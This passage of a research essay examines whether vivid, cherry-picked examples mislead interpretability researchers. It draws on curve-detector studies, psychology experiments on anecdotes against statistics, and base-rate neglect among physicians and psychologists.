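Hooke's picture established that cork contains cells. Biologists had to look at many other tissues before they could conclude that all plants and animals consist of cells, or say what cells do, and they didn't do so until the late 1830s, more than 170 years later.

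The same gap appears in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a defence of the field as a whole. Potts answers the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved any models by listing cases where it did. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build a better one. Later, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, led to better designs for a different type of language model. Potts urges sceptics to proceed "claim by claim" instead of dismissing the entire field.

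These cases refute the claim that interpretability never improves models. They can't show how often it does, because Potts doesn't count the projects that led nowhere. He also acknowledges that, as of August 2025, he still had no success story for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour. As far as the public knows, the developers fixed it without identifying any responsible mechanism inside the model.

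To show that something is common, researchers have to count. Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, invented four sets of test results for 50 people. The average gain was 57.36 points and highly significant in all four sets, but everybody improved in one set while six people got worse in another. Speelman and McGann recommend defining what counts as an effect in one person and then reporting how many people showed it, with 80% as a rough benchmark for "most". An interpretability paper could do the same by stating which prompts or features its claim covers, what counts as a success and how many succeeded. Even if the pattern in the picture of the curve detectors' weights is very unlikely to be noise, it concerns one family of neurons and doesn't show how many others are as orderly.

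### What a claim about meaning needs

A claim about what a neuron detects needs evidence against rival interpretations. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a neuron whose top-activating images included many clocks. Anyone who saw only those images might have called it a clock detector. The researchers split their claim that the neuron detects curves into parts that could each be false independently. Curves had to cause the activation, not something that tends to accompany them. The neuron also had to respond to curves of many sizes and colours and have no important second function. Together, the family of curve detectors had to cover every orientation.

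To test whether the neuron was responding to curves or to clocks, the researchers drew artificial images containing only curves. Some of these raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The researchers also varied the curves' radius, orientation and colour, and tested angles. Of the angles, those closest to the neuron's preferred curve produced the strongest response.

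To look for a second function, Cammarata hand-sorted more than 800 images from across the neuron's activation range, without seeing how strongly each had activated it. When the neuron was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve, but strong activation was rare. The researchers therefore weighted the images by activation, so that one image with an activation of 30 counted as much as 30 images with an activation of 1. On this measure, good and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, partly because a visualisation revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation again relies on judging a picture by eye, so the artificial curves are stronger evidence.

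In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested their interpretation of the weights by setting the weights of a new artificial network by hand, so that it would detect curves the way they thought the original did. Its neurons responded to artificial curves much as the original neurons did, across a range of sizes and orientations. The picture of the weights was good evidence that the weights had some structure, but the reconstruction was needed to show that the researchers' account of that structure could produce a curve detector.

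## Whether anecdotes change minds more than statistics do

Critics of vivid examples assume that a striking case persuades readers more than the same information in a duller form. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1970s, and economists have recently started to as well. Most participants in these studies were students or online volunteers judging things like courses, products and medical treatments. The results are far more mixed than common sense suggests.

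Part of the confusion arises because the experiments make different comparisons. In a vividness experiment, everyone gets the same message, but some people get it in concrete language or with pictures. In an anecdote experiment, some people get a single case and others get figures summarising many cases, so the content changes along with the style. If the anecdote is more persuasive, vividness is only one possible reason.

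### The early experiments

In 1977 Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett studied how undergraduates choose their courses. Recommendations from a handful of other students influenced the choices, while average ratings from hundreds of students did not, as Michal, Zhong and Shah (2021) recount in *When and why do people act on flawed science?*. Statistically, the averages deserved more weight. If individual opinions of a course have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 4 opinions has a standard error of 1/√4 = 0.5, which is ten times the standard error for the average of 400 opinions, 1/√400 = 0.05.

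This experiment used anecdotes, so it can't show that vividness caused the effect. A student who recommends a course may also explain what is good about it. An average rating doesn't include those reasons, and it isn't irrational to want them.

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Six years later, Taylor, Thompson and two colleagues suggested that people believe in the effect because vivid messages seem more persuasive than they are. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change attitudes any more than the dull ones did.

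However, the evidence for "no effect" was thin. Blondé and Girandola's dataset includes only one experiment from that paper, with 33 participants. Its estimate was slightly negative but too imprecise to rule out a vividness effect larger than the average they later calculated.

### When vivid detail gets in the way

Flaws in the experiments could also explain why some studies found no vividness effect. In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000), Smith and Shaffer note that many of the studies in the 1982 review varied vividness in questionable ways, such as by comparing a video with a printed text. Most vividness studies also didn't check whether participants found the vivid version more vivid. But a weak manipulation should only shrink an effect towards zero, so it wouldn't explain why some experiments found vivid messages less persuasive.

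Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, found that a vivid message was less memorable and less persuasive than a dull one when people came across it seemingly by accident. The study tested Taylor and Thompson's suggestion that vividness mainly helps a message win attention, which it doesn't need to do in a laboratory where participants have nothing else to look at. On that account, the seemingly accidental encounter should have favoured the vivid version.

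The wording of the messages suggests why. One argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because terrorists want publicity. The vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Smith and Shaffer point out that anyone who pictures a foaming martyr on their own flight will probably want to hear about the threat, which is the opposite of what the message recommended.

They tested this idea with health warnings. The plain version said that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid version mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and another described reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". Participants rated both as more vivid than the plain version, but they recalled an average of 6.5 arguments from the version with the accidents and 4.2 from each of the other two. These averages come from only 43 people, and the versions differed in more than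 how well the imagery fitted the message. Blondé and Girandola later looked for the same pattern across 31 experiments on attitudes and found no significant difference between vivid details that fitted the argument and those that didn't.

Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, offered another explanation for the mix of positive, negative and null results. They proposed that the effect of vivid detail depends on how favourable the thoughts it brings to mind are. On this account, a picture that prompts unfavourable thoughts will make a message less persuasive, and one that prompts both kinds may have no effect.

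### The average effect

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 vividness experiments with a total of 7,575 participants. To compare results measured on different scales, they used a standardised difference:

d = (mean with the vivid message − mean with the dull message) / standard deviation

They found an average d of 0.31 for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions, such as intending to stop smoking. On a seven-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, a d of 0.31 would be just under half a point. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the vivid message would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the dull one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

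The true average is probably smaller. The calculated average fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions without the most extreme results. Blondé and Girandola also excluded 30 of the 57 eligible articles because they couldn't get the text or the necessary data. This left out non-significant results that the original researchers had reported without means, which raises the average. They don't report how many experiments this affected. If there were 20, with an average effect of zero, and every experiment counted equally, the average for attitudes would drop from 0.31 to 0.20.

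A plot of effect against sample size was lopsided, as it would be if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. A formal test for this bias narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). Blondé and Girandola took this as a sign that bias was unlikely, but a near miss with a few dozen studies is weak evidence of no bias.

The average also combines very different results. About three-quarters of the variation between them seems to reflect real differences between the experiments, which varied vividness in twelve ways. Only three experiments directly compared a statistic with an anecdote or narrative. The statistic was very slightly ahead in one (d = −0.08), while the narrative was slightly ahead in another (0.12) and far ahead in the third (2.22).

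Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared anecdotes with statistics across 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* and found that neither is more persuasive in general. Anecdotes are more persuasive when emotional engagement is high, as when the issue involves a severe threat, health or the reader personally. Statistics are more persuasive when the threat is mild, the issue is unrelated to health, or it affects other people.

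Most of these experiments measured whether people moved towards the position a message recommended, but sometimes they were right to move. To show that an anecdote misleads people, researchers need a case where they know how far people should move.

### An anecdote beside a statistic

In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) tested an anecdote about a patient whom the statistics already included. Participants read about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections had relieved chronic headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some then read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches had persisted. Jamie had no side effects and was already counted among the 12.7% of failures, so the story should not have changed participants' views of the treatment.

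It made people considerably less likely to think that the injections worked. The effect appeared again in a second experiment, in which the researchers stated the failure rate explicitly. Adding a story about a patient who recovered did not reliably cancel the effect.

A third experiment, with 1,539 participants, tested whether a better display of the statistic would reduce the anecdote's influence. Some people saw a chart of 100 small figures, coloured by outcome, with Jamie's figure circled when the anecdote was included. The chart raised confidence in the treatment by 1.02 units on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, while the anecdote lowered it by 1.49. The anecdote's effect was the same with and without the chart, to within about half a unit. People who understood the statistic better were just as susceptible to the anecdote.

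By contrast, a positive story about a patient who recovered did not make participants any more confident when they had already seen the trial result. On its own, the story persuaded people about as well as the trial result did. They had some grounds for this, because they knew that the patient had been in a trial and could reasonably guess that others had fared similarly.

One objection is that participants may have assumed the researchers had a reason for telling them about Jamie, since people usually mention things because they are relevant. Line and colleagues reply that the positive story should then have had an effect too, and it didn't. This reply isn't decisive, because a success adds little to a success rate of 87.3%, even for someone who assumes it is relevant, whereas a failure is a surprise. The researchers also didn't compare a vivid failure with a dull one, so the harm could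 come from the bad news and not from the way they told it.

Michal and colleagues found that opening a news article with an anecdote made no significant difference to how strong or persuasive students found the evidence, or to whether they would adopt the method described. Each of the 87 students read two invented articles about deliberately flawed studies. One study claimed that exercising while learning helps people pick up a language, and the other that a tidy classroom improves test results. For each student, one article opened with a story about a child and the other with neutral text of similar length.

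This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. The average persuasiveness rating was 3.29 out of 5 with the story and 2.93 without it. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives a d of about 0.32, close to the average in the vividness meta-analysis. With 87 students, an effect of that size can easily fail to reach significance. However, the story made almost no difference to willingness to adopt the method (averages of 3.62 and 3.60).

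Prior belief mattered much more. Students rated the evidence for the tidy classroom as weaker than the evidence for exercise (2.60 against 3.29), and half of them spotted one of its flaws. Yet they were more willing to adopt the tidy classroom (3.87 against 3.25), often because the idea matched their own experience.

### What people remember a day later

Researchers seldom act on a paper right after reading it, so what they remember later may matter more than their first impression. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) had people estimate how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of an imaginary product would be positive. Each participant judged three products. They received a statistic about one (such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive), a single review with a story about another (such as a restaurant visit with stale fish and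 a rude waiter), and no information about the third. They gave estimates immediately and a day later, with money at stake both times.

After a day, the effect of the stories on people's estimates had faded by 33%, and the effect of the statistics by 73%. This difference can reverse which one has the larger effect. If a statistic initially moves someone's estimate by 20 points and a story moves it by 10, then a day later the statistic's effect is 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 points and the story's is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7. A statistic whose initial effect is less than about two and a half times that of a story would have the smaller effect after a day.

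The cause seems to be that statistics are easy to mix up. When Graeber and colleagues raised the number of products from one to three and then six, the gap between stories and statistics widened. Stories also faded faster when they resembled each other. Participants who recalled what type of information they had received, and whether it was positive, showed almost no gap, which suggests that the others had lost track of the statistic rather than come to find it less convincing.

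When the researchers asked people to imagine a typical review while reading a statistic, this did not change people's immediate estimates, but it made the statistic's effect last longer, even though the imagined details were made up. Vivid detail can therefore also help people retain a statistic.

This experiment shows that the weight people give to stories relative to statistics shifts with time, even though no new evidence has arrived. It doesn't show that people overreact to stories. Nobody can calculate exactly how much a description of stale fish should change an estimate, since other customers may well have been served from the same kitchen.

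### Stories that people know to be irrelevant

Two of the same economists and a new colleague supplied the missing benchmark in *Learning From False Stories* (2026). Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann told 1,500 people about imaginary companies, each of which had received some share of positive evaluations from analysts. Every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely, so the best first guess was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a paragraph praising or criticizing things such as the company's leadership. Finally, they learned whether the recommendation was about this company or a different one. If it was about a different one, they should have returned to 50%, whatever they had read.

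After a bare recommendation, people's estimates stayed close to 50%, ending up 1.3 percentage points away in the direction of the irrelevant advice. After a story, they ended up 4.2 points away. A single relevant positive recommendation should raise the estimate from 50% to about 67%, so a story that people knew to be irrelevant had about a quarter of the effect that a relevant recommendation should have.

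Musolff and colleagues then varied the conditions. The table gives the average distance from 50%, in percentage points, after people had learned that the information was irrelevant:

| Version | Bare recommendation | With story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Video | 1.7 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Reminder on the answer screen (video) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Irrelevance known before the story (video) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
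| Neutral story (text) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The video version comes closest to a pure test of vividness, because an animated analyst spoke the same words that other participants read. The words mattered more than the medium. Video widened the gap between the story and the bare recommendation by about one point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

Knowing in advance that a story was irrelevant barely helped. People who were told before reading a story that it was about another company still moved 3.1 points further than people given only a recommendation. The stories also made them slightly more confident in their less accurate answers. When the researchers later asked whether the irrelevant story had influenced them, the effect was much larger among those who said yes, who had noticed the influence but failed to undo it. Those who said no had still moved by about one point.

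In the neutral version, the analyst again called the company good or bad, but the rest of the paragraph listed facts such as its industry and office locations. The remaining difference of 0.9 points was not statistically significant, and Musolff and colleagues conclude that the praise and criticism caused the effect. They may be right, but the data are inconclusive. The uncertainty around the neutral result runs from −0.7 to 2.4 points, and its upper end matches the estimate for the original text stories. The gap between the two estimates is only about one and a half times its standard error.

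### What carries over to model internals

None of these experiments involved model internals, so applying their results to interpretability requires inferences, some safer than others.

Few readers have strong feelings about most of the field's examples, such as a neuron that responds to curves or a feature that responds to Arabic script. If the pattern Freling and colleagues found holds here, a good statistic should persuade readers of such papers at least as well as a good example. But a feature labelled "deception" suggests a severe threat that could affect readers, so anecdotes about it should persuade them more than statistics. Readers would then be most likely to overrate single cases in the research that matters most for safety.

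The stories in Musolff and colleagues' experiment, however, praised or criticised a company's management in fairly bland business language and weren't frightening. A showcase example in an interpretability paper can also be neutral in content and still work as praise for the method that found it. A feature that responds to Arabic script and hardly anything else arouses no emotion about Arabic, but it makes the sparse autoencoder look very good. If favourable evaluation is what has a lasting effect, neutral subject matter offers researchers less protection against being misled than it seems to.

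The memory results probably carry over best, at least in direction. Researchers read many papers with similar-looking scores, a situation in which statistics get mixed up, and they may choose a method to build on months later. Many will remember the Dallas example, but fewer will remember how often the tracing method failed. However, Graeber and colleagues measured forgetting over a single day and had people answer from memory, whereas a researcher can reopen the paper. The risk is greatest for judgements people make without checking, such as which methods seem promising.

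Vivid failures could mislead researchers as much as vivid successes. In the B-12 experiments, a success story added nothing to the persuasive effect of a high success rate, but a single failure story weakened that effect substantially. Similarly, a reader who knows that a method works on 87% of features might abandon it after one embarrassing failure. Critics of interpretability can cite many memorable failures, such as the saliency maps of the bird.

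Some of the apparent power of examples may come from prior belief. A researcher who already expects networks to contain tidy, nameable features may accept a weak paper that shows one, just as the students in Michal and colleagues' study accepted the tidy classroom. An observer who saw a striking picture convince such a reader would blame the picture rather than the prior belief. The 1988 experiments also showed that people can find a message highly persuasive even when it hasn't changed anyone's attitude, so a critic's sense that a picture is persuasive is poor evidence that it has persuaded researchers.

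In the experiments with a clear benchmark on a percentage scale, stories added about three points of error. A reader who mistook the feature found by search in the invented autoencoder for a random draw would be 99.8% sure that clear features are common, instead of about 50%. The cases are too different to compare exactly, but an undisclosed search can clearly mislead readers far more than a colourful description can.

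Disclosing how an example was found may not be enough to prevent misjudgement. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* argues that people cannot recognise and correct for the way a sample reached them, so a biased sample biases their judgement even when they reason well from what they see. If this applies to interpretability researchers, some of them will treat an example as typical even after reading that it was cherry-picked, whether or not it is vivid.

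## Whether expertise protects against the error

People who read interpretability papers usually have technical training and use statistics at work, so they might be harder to mislead than the students and online volunteers in the experiments on anecdotes. Psychologists have mostly tested whether expertise protects against such errors by studying base-rate neglect, in which people judge a case by how it looks and give too little weight to how common such cases are. A reader who sees one clear feature and doesn't ask how many others are clear makes the same mistake. Physicians, psychology graduate students and experienced army officers have all made versions of it.

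### Engineers and lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told volunteers that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told 85 people that the set contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the set, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One described Jack, who didn't care about politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

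Bayes' rule determines how far apart the two groups should be, even though nobody knows how much better Jack's description fits an engineer than a lawyer. If that likelihood ratio is R, the odds that Jack is an engineer are:

first group: 30/70 × R

second group: 70/30 × R

Dividing the second by the first cancels R and leaves 49/9, or about 5.4. If a description leaves the first group at even odds, the second group should therefore be at 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84%. But the average estimate across the five descriptions was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

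The participants did understand the proportions. When they judged a random member of the set without a description, they typically and correctly answered 30% in the first group and 70% in the second. But they also read about Dick, a capable, motivated and well-liked married man of 30. Kahneman and Tversky had written this description to fit both professions equally, and the participants agreed that it did. The typical estimate for Dick was still 50% in both groups, so participants stopped using the proportions when they had a description, even though it didn't help them tell which profession he was in.

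Dick is a very bland character. If a case this dull can lead people to ignore a base rate, then replacing a paper's striking examples with boring ones may not help its readers much.

### Knowing that the evidence is weak

Kahneman and Tversky also tested 114 graduate students in psychology at three major American universities. The students read a sketch of Tom W., a tidy-minded, rather cold young man who was fond of bad puns, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% thought computer science more likely than humanities and education. Another group had estimated that humanities and education had 20% of all graduate students and computer science 7%, so a computer science student would have to be about three times as likely as a humanities or education student to match the sketch for the two fields to be equally probable.

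The students didn't believe the sketch was that informative, though it could have been. A psychologist had supposedly based it on projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material, and the students estimated that predictions of someone's field from such tests would be correct 23% of the time. Someone who ignored the sketch and always guessed humanities and education would have been right about 20% of the time.

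In a related experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group of volunteers that people like them made correct predictions from such sketches about 55% of the time, and told another group that the figure was about 27%. The second group was less confident, but still gave its first choices an average probability of 56%, and its rankings were no closer to the base rates than the first group's. Readers who learn that a paper's examples are cherry-picked might likewise feel less sure of a conclusion without changing it.

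Long experience didn't protect the officers who assessed candidates for the Israeli army's officer school from this error. They knew from research that their assessments correlated only 0.2 to 0.4 with later performance. With a correlation of 0.3, the best predictions would vary only 0.3 times as much as the actual grades, because most of what separates good candidates from bad ones is unpredictable. But in over 200 cases, the officers' predictions varied as much as the grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

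### A test for a rare disease

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. In the problem, the disease affects one person in 1,000, the test has a false positive rate of 5%, and nothing is known about the person's symptoms.

It helps to imagine 1,000 people taking the test, and to assume that it never misses a case:

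| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy | 50 | 949 | 999 |
| Total | 51 | 949 | 1,000 |

Only 1 of the 51 people who test positive has the disease, so the answer is about 2%. Calculating with odds gives the same result. The odds before the test are 1 to 999, and a positive result is 1 / 0.05 = 20 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it. The odds after the test are therefore 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50.

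According to Cosmides and Tooby (1996), 18% of the Harvard group answered 2%, and 45% answered 95%, which is the chance that a healthy person will test negative. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes a similar confusion, in which clinicians mistake the chance that a sick patient will test positive for the chance that a patient who tests positive is sick.

An interpretability researcher can make the same error by assuming that a neuron with recipes at the top of its list of examples probably detects recipes. This doesn't follow from the fact that a neuron that detects recipes will probably have such a list. Suppose that 5 neurons in 100 respond to a single topic, and that all 5 have tidy lists, meaning that their top examples share a topic. If a quarter of the other 95 also have tidy lists, there are about 29 tidy lists, and only 5 of them (17%) belong to neurons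 that respond to a single topic.

The Harvard group's error was partly excusable, because the problem omitted how often the test detects the disease. Also, 2% is correct only if the person was chosen at random from the population, and doctors mostly test people who have some reason to be tested. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that when another team repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students got it right.

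*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them physicians. The question stated that the test detects every case, which removed the first excuse for the error, but the median answer was still 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports that 414 Istanbul family doctors interviewed in 2021 and 2022 also put the probability at 95%.

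### What experience adds

Morgan and colleagues also asked about realistic patients, which gives experience a better chance to help. The table compares the median estimates of 290 residents, who are doctors still in training, with those of 202 attending physicians, who have finished it. All figures are the probability of disease after a positive test, in percent:

| Condition | Evidence | Residents | Attending physicians |
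|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer | 3–9 | 60 | 50 |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 2–11 | 75 | 60 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3 | 77.5 | 90 |

The attending physicians did somewhat better on two conditions and worse on one, but these differences were small compared with the errors both groups made.

A practitioner's estimate after a test can be too high because the starting estimate was too high or because the practitioner read too much into the result. To separate the two, Morgan and colleagues divided each practitioner's odds after the test by their odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the practitioner implicitly used. For urinary tract infections, the median ratio was 9, which matches the evidence. The error came from the starting estimate, typically 20% for a man whose real probability was at most 1%. For the heart condition, practitioners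 also read far too much into the test, implicitly using a ratio of 21 when the evidence supports 2 to 2.7. Across all the scenarios, starting too high was the bigger problem.

A reader could give an example the right weight and still overestimate a method because they overestimate how often such methods work. More experience doesn't necessarily fix this. The Psychonomic Society's *#goCRPI* describes a study of how medical residents' estimates of disease prevalence changed over three years of training. The estimates moved closer to each other, but on average they got no closer to the truth. Similarly, if interpretability researchers come to agree on what a typical feature looks like, their agreement isn't much evidence that they are right.

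### The case that people do use base rates

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had exaggerated how much people neglect base rates. In his reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates to some extent, and how much depends on the task. Even in the experiment with engineers and lawyers, the small difference between the groups was statistically significant. Koehler found that people rely on base rates more when they have learned them from experience, can think of them as frequencies, and have base rates that are reliable and more informative than the details of the case. He also objected that few real problems match the textbook closely enough for Bayes' rule to determine the right answer. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater? (1996)*, a published reply, calls his critique persuasive but suggests that he may have overstated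 it, and defends both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard.

Real problems often fail to meet the condition of random sampling. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, reran the engineer and lawyer problem and argued that people treat it as a problem of revising a probability only if they think the descriptions were randomly sampled. Someone who suspects that the experimenter picked Jack because he sounds like an engineer has less reason to rely on the base rate of 30 engineers in 100. Readers of interpretability papers would often be right to suspect that a showcase example was picked in a similar way.

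The other main reply concerns how problems present their numbers. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer recalls wondering what a positive result would mean on his way to an HIV test he needed for an American green card. About 0.02% of German men had the virus, the test detected 99% of infections, and 0.5% of uninfected men tested positive anyway. He found the answer much easier to work out by imagining 10,000 men. Two would have the virus and test positive, and about 50 of the others would test positive too, so a man who tested positive would have a 2 in 52 chance of having the virus, or about 4%.

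Numbers like these are natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in one real or imagined sample. If *a* people test positive and have the disease, and *b* people test positive without having it, the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is *a* / (*a* + *b*). The two counts already include the base rate, so nobody has to remember to include it separately.

Cosmides and Tooby tried this on the Harvard problem, with 25 Stanford students for each version. Only 12% answered the original correctly, compared with 56% for a version with frequencies and 76% for one that also led students through the intermediate counts. The new versions differed from the original in several other ways, such as stating that the test detects every case, but Cosmides and Tooby found in later experiments that the frequencies mattered most.

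The average benefit is much smaller than this. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 20 years of such experiments and found that natural frequencies raise the share of correct answers from 4% to 24% (cited in Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018, *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*). The participants included medical professionals, students and laypeople. The format helps a great deal in relative terms, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong.

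Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies (counts of cases) mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Interpretability researchers would probably do better than the students did overall. A paper might therefore help its readers by writing "of the 40 features with tidy lists, 12 passed the full test" rather than giving two percentages.

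However, no format can supply a base rate that nobody has measured, or show which base rate to use. Gigerenzer noticed that he belonged to several groups with different rates of HIV. A feature also belongs to several groups, such as all the features of its autoencoder, those from the same layer, and those active about as often. The share of clear features may differ between these groups, so a researcher has to decide which group's share to use as the base rate.

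### Research psychologists and small samples

Trained scientists can also expect too much of a small sample, even if it is random. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman reported how 84 professional psychologists answered questions about research decisions. One question described an experiment on 20 people with a significant result (z = 2.23, where anything above 1.96 counts as significant). The psychologists had to estimate the chance that 10 more people, analyzed separately, would also show a significant effect, by a more lenient test requiring only z = 1.645.

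The median answer was 85%. To check it, suppose the real effect is exactly as large as it looked in the first experiment. The expected z shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so for 10 people it is:

2.23 × √(10/20) ≈ 1.58

The expected result is just below the 1.645 that the researcher needs. Chance will push the actual result up about as often as down, so the probability of success is about 47%. The real figure is probably lower, because researchers tend to follow up effects that looked large, and some of those looked large by luck.

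These psychologists used statistics in their work, so they resemble interpretability researchers more than physicians do. But the evidence is old and thin. Peer Community In, which reviews study plans before researchers carry them out, called the 1971 article "shockingly sparse" on its methods when it recommended a replication that Hong and Feldman planned in 2023.

Training may help with this error. In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker had 100 people with backgrounds in science or social science practise on samples of different sizes, shown as clouds of points. The participants got better at judging whether two samples came from the same population, and 38% reported learning to wait for larger samples before answering.

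An interpretability researcher would make the equivalent of the psychologists' error by looking at 10 random features, finding that 8 are clear, and concluding that about 80% of all features are clear. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 44% to 97%.

### Doctors and machine-learning experts

Two experiments come closer to AI, though both are old for the field. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) trained a small neural network on the records of about 30,000 heart failure patients to predict who would die within a year. They showed 14 doctors different combinations of information about the network, such as its accuracy, simplified versions of its reasoning, and predictions for individual patients. The doctors rated their confidence in the network after each combination. Thirty computer scientists with machine learning backgrounds saw the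 same material and predicted how confident an average doctor would be.

The computer scientists expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except the training method, but the doctors gave higher ratings to four other combinations of information. Doctors became much more confident when they could change a patient's details and see how the predicted risk changed, and only a little more confident when they learned whether the patient had survived, which was the reverse of what the computer scientists had predicted.

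One patient's survival is weak evidence about a network that predicts probabilities, so the doctors may have been right to give it little weight. Their responses therefore don't establish that an engaging demonstration persuades doctors more than the truth does. Lahav and colleagues also needed more participants to get statistically significant results, and they did not test whether the computer scientists could resist a persuasive example themselves. At most, the experiment suggests that experts are poor judges of what will persuade others, and that an interpretability researcher may therefore not foresee how a particular example will affect readers.

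### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice when an image classifier is wrong. They ran 19 small studies with 950 online workers in total from Mechanical Turk, who on average had little more than heard of machine learning. In one task, participants saw a photograph, such as one of a bird, and an explanation of the network's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class. They judged whether the prediction was correct.

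Participants believed between 54% and 67% of the wrong predictions, depending on the type of explanation and the images. For bird photographs with GradCAM heat maps, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so they were only 1.08 times as likely to believe a prediction when it was correct. A viewer who initially gives the network a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only 52% after finding the heat map convincing.

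Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but they had no group that judged predictions without an explanation. They left it out because, without class names, that group would have had no basis for judging. People who are unsure may tend to answer "correct", so the experiment can't show how much of their belief the explanations caused. The tiny likelihood ratio doesn't depend on this, since it compares right and wrong predictions that came with the same kind of explanation.

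The heat maps were more useful when participants could compare them. Shown four possible predictions side by side, each with its own heat map, participants picked the correct bird 71% of the time when the network's prediction was right and 26% when it was wrong. Guessing would have given 25%. The maps helped people work out which bird the network had predicted, but not whether the prediction was wrong.

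One of the other methods, ProtoPNet, explains a prediction with examples. It matches parts of the photograph to parts of training images, such as a wing to a similar wing. Participants believed 54% of its wrong predictions. Their ratings of how similar the matched parts looked did not correlate significantly with the network's similarity scores, so a match can look good to a person for reasons that have little to do with why the network made it.

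After the task, participants rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.8 on average, where 4 meant "good". The average fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse. Interpretability researchers rarely get such scores.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment in which interpretability researchers judge the same finding with and without a striking example. Any conclusion about whether such examples mislead them is therefore an inference from studies of other people doing other tasks.

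The evidence most strongly supports the claim that training alone doesn't make people immune. Physicians learn about base rates and still neglect them, and the psychology students relied on a sketch they considered nearly useless. In the B-12 story experiments, people who understood the statistic better were no less susceptible to the anecdote. Interpretability researchers are unlikely to be a complete exception.

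The size of interpretability researchers' error is much less certain. The physicians and psychologists had to give a quick intuitive answer, whereas a researcher who doubts an example can often rerun the analysis on random features. Interpretability researchers are also probably more numerate than most of the people in these studies, and many know the history of saliency maps. However, physicians have published figures for how common diseases are, while a comparable figure may not exist for a new interpretability method.

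A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would read the same short report and statistics about an autoencoder, then estimate what share of its features a blinded rater would find clear. A random half would also see a few striking features, with a note on how the report's writers found them. Since the true share would be known, any larger error in that half than in the other half would be the effect of the examples. A third group would need to see dull features instead, because even Dick's bland description led people to ignore a base rate.

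## How often convincing examples turn out to be unrepresentative

How far a reader should trust a convincing example depends partly on how often equally convincing examples mislead. Nobody has counted this for interpretability as a whole. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) came closest, more or less by accident, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked for meaningful neurons and found plenty using one dataset, but many of the meanings disappeared when they tried a second.

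### One neuron, three meanings

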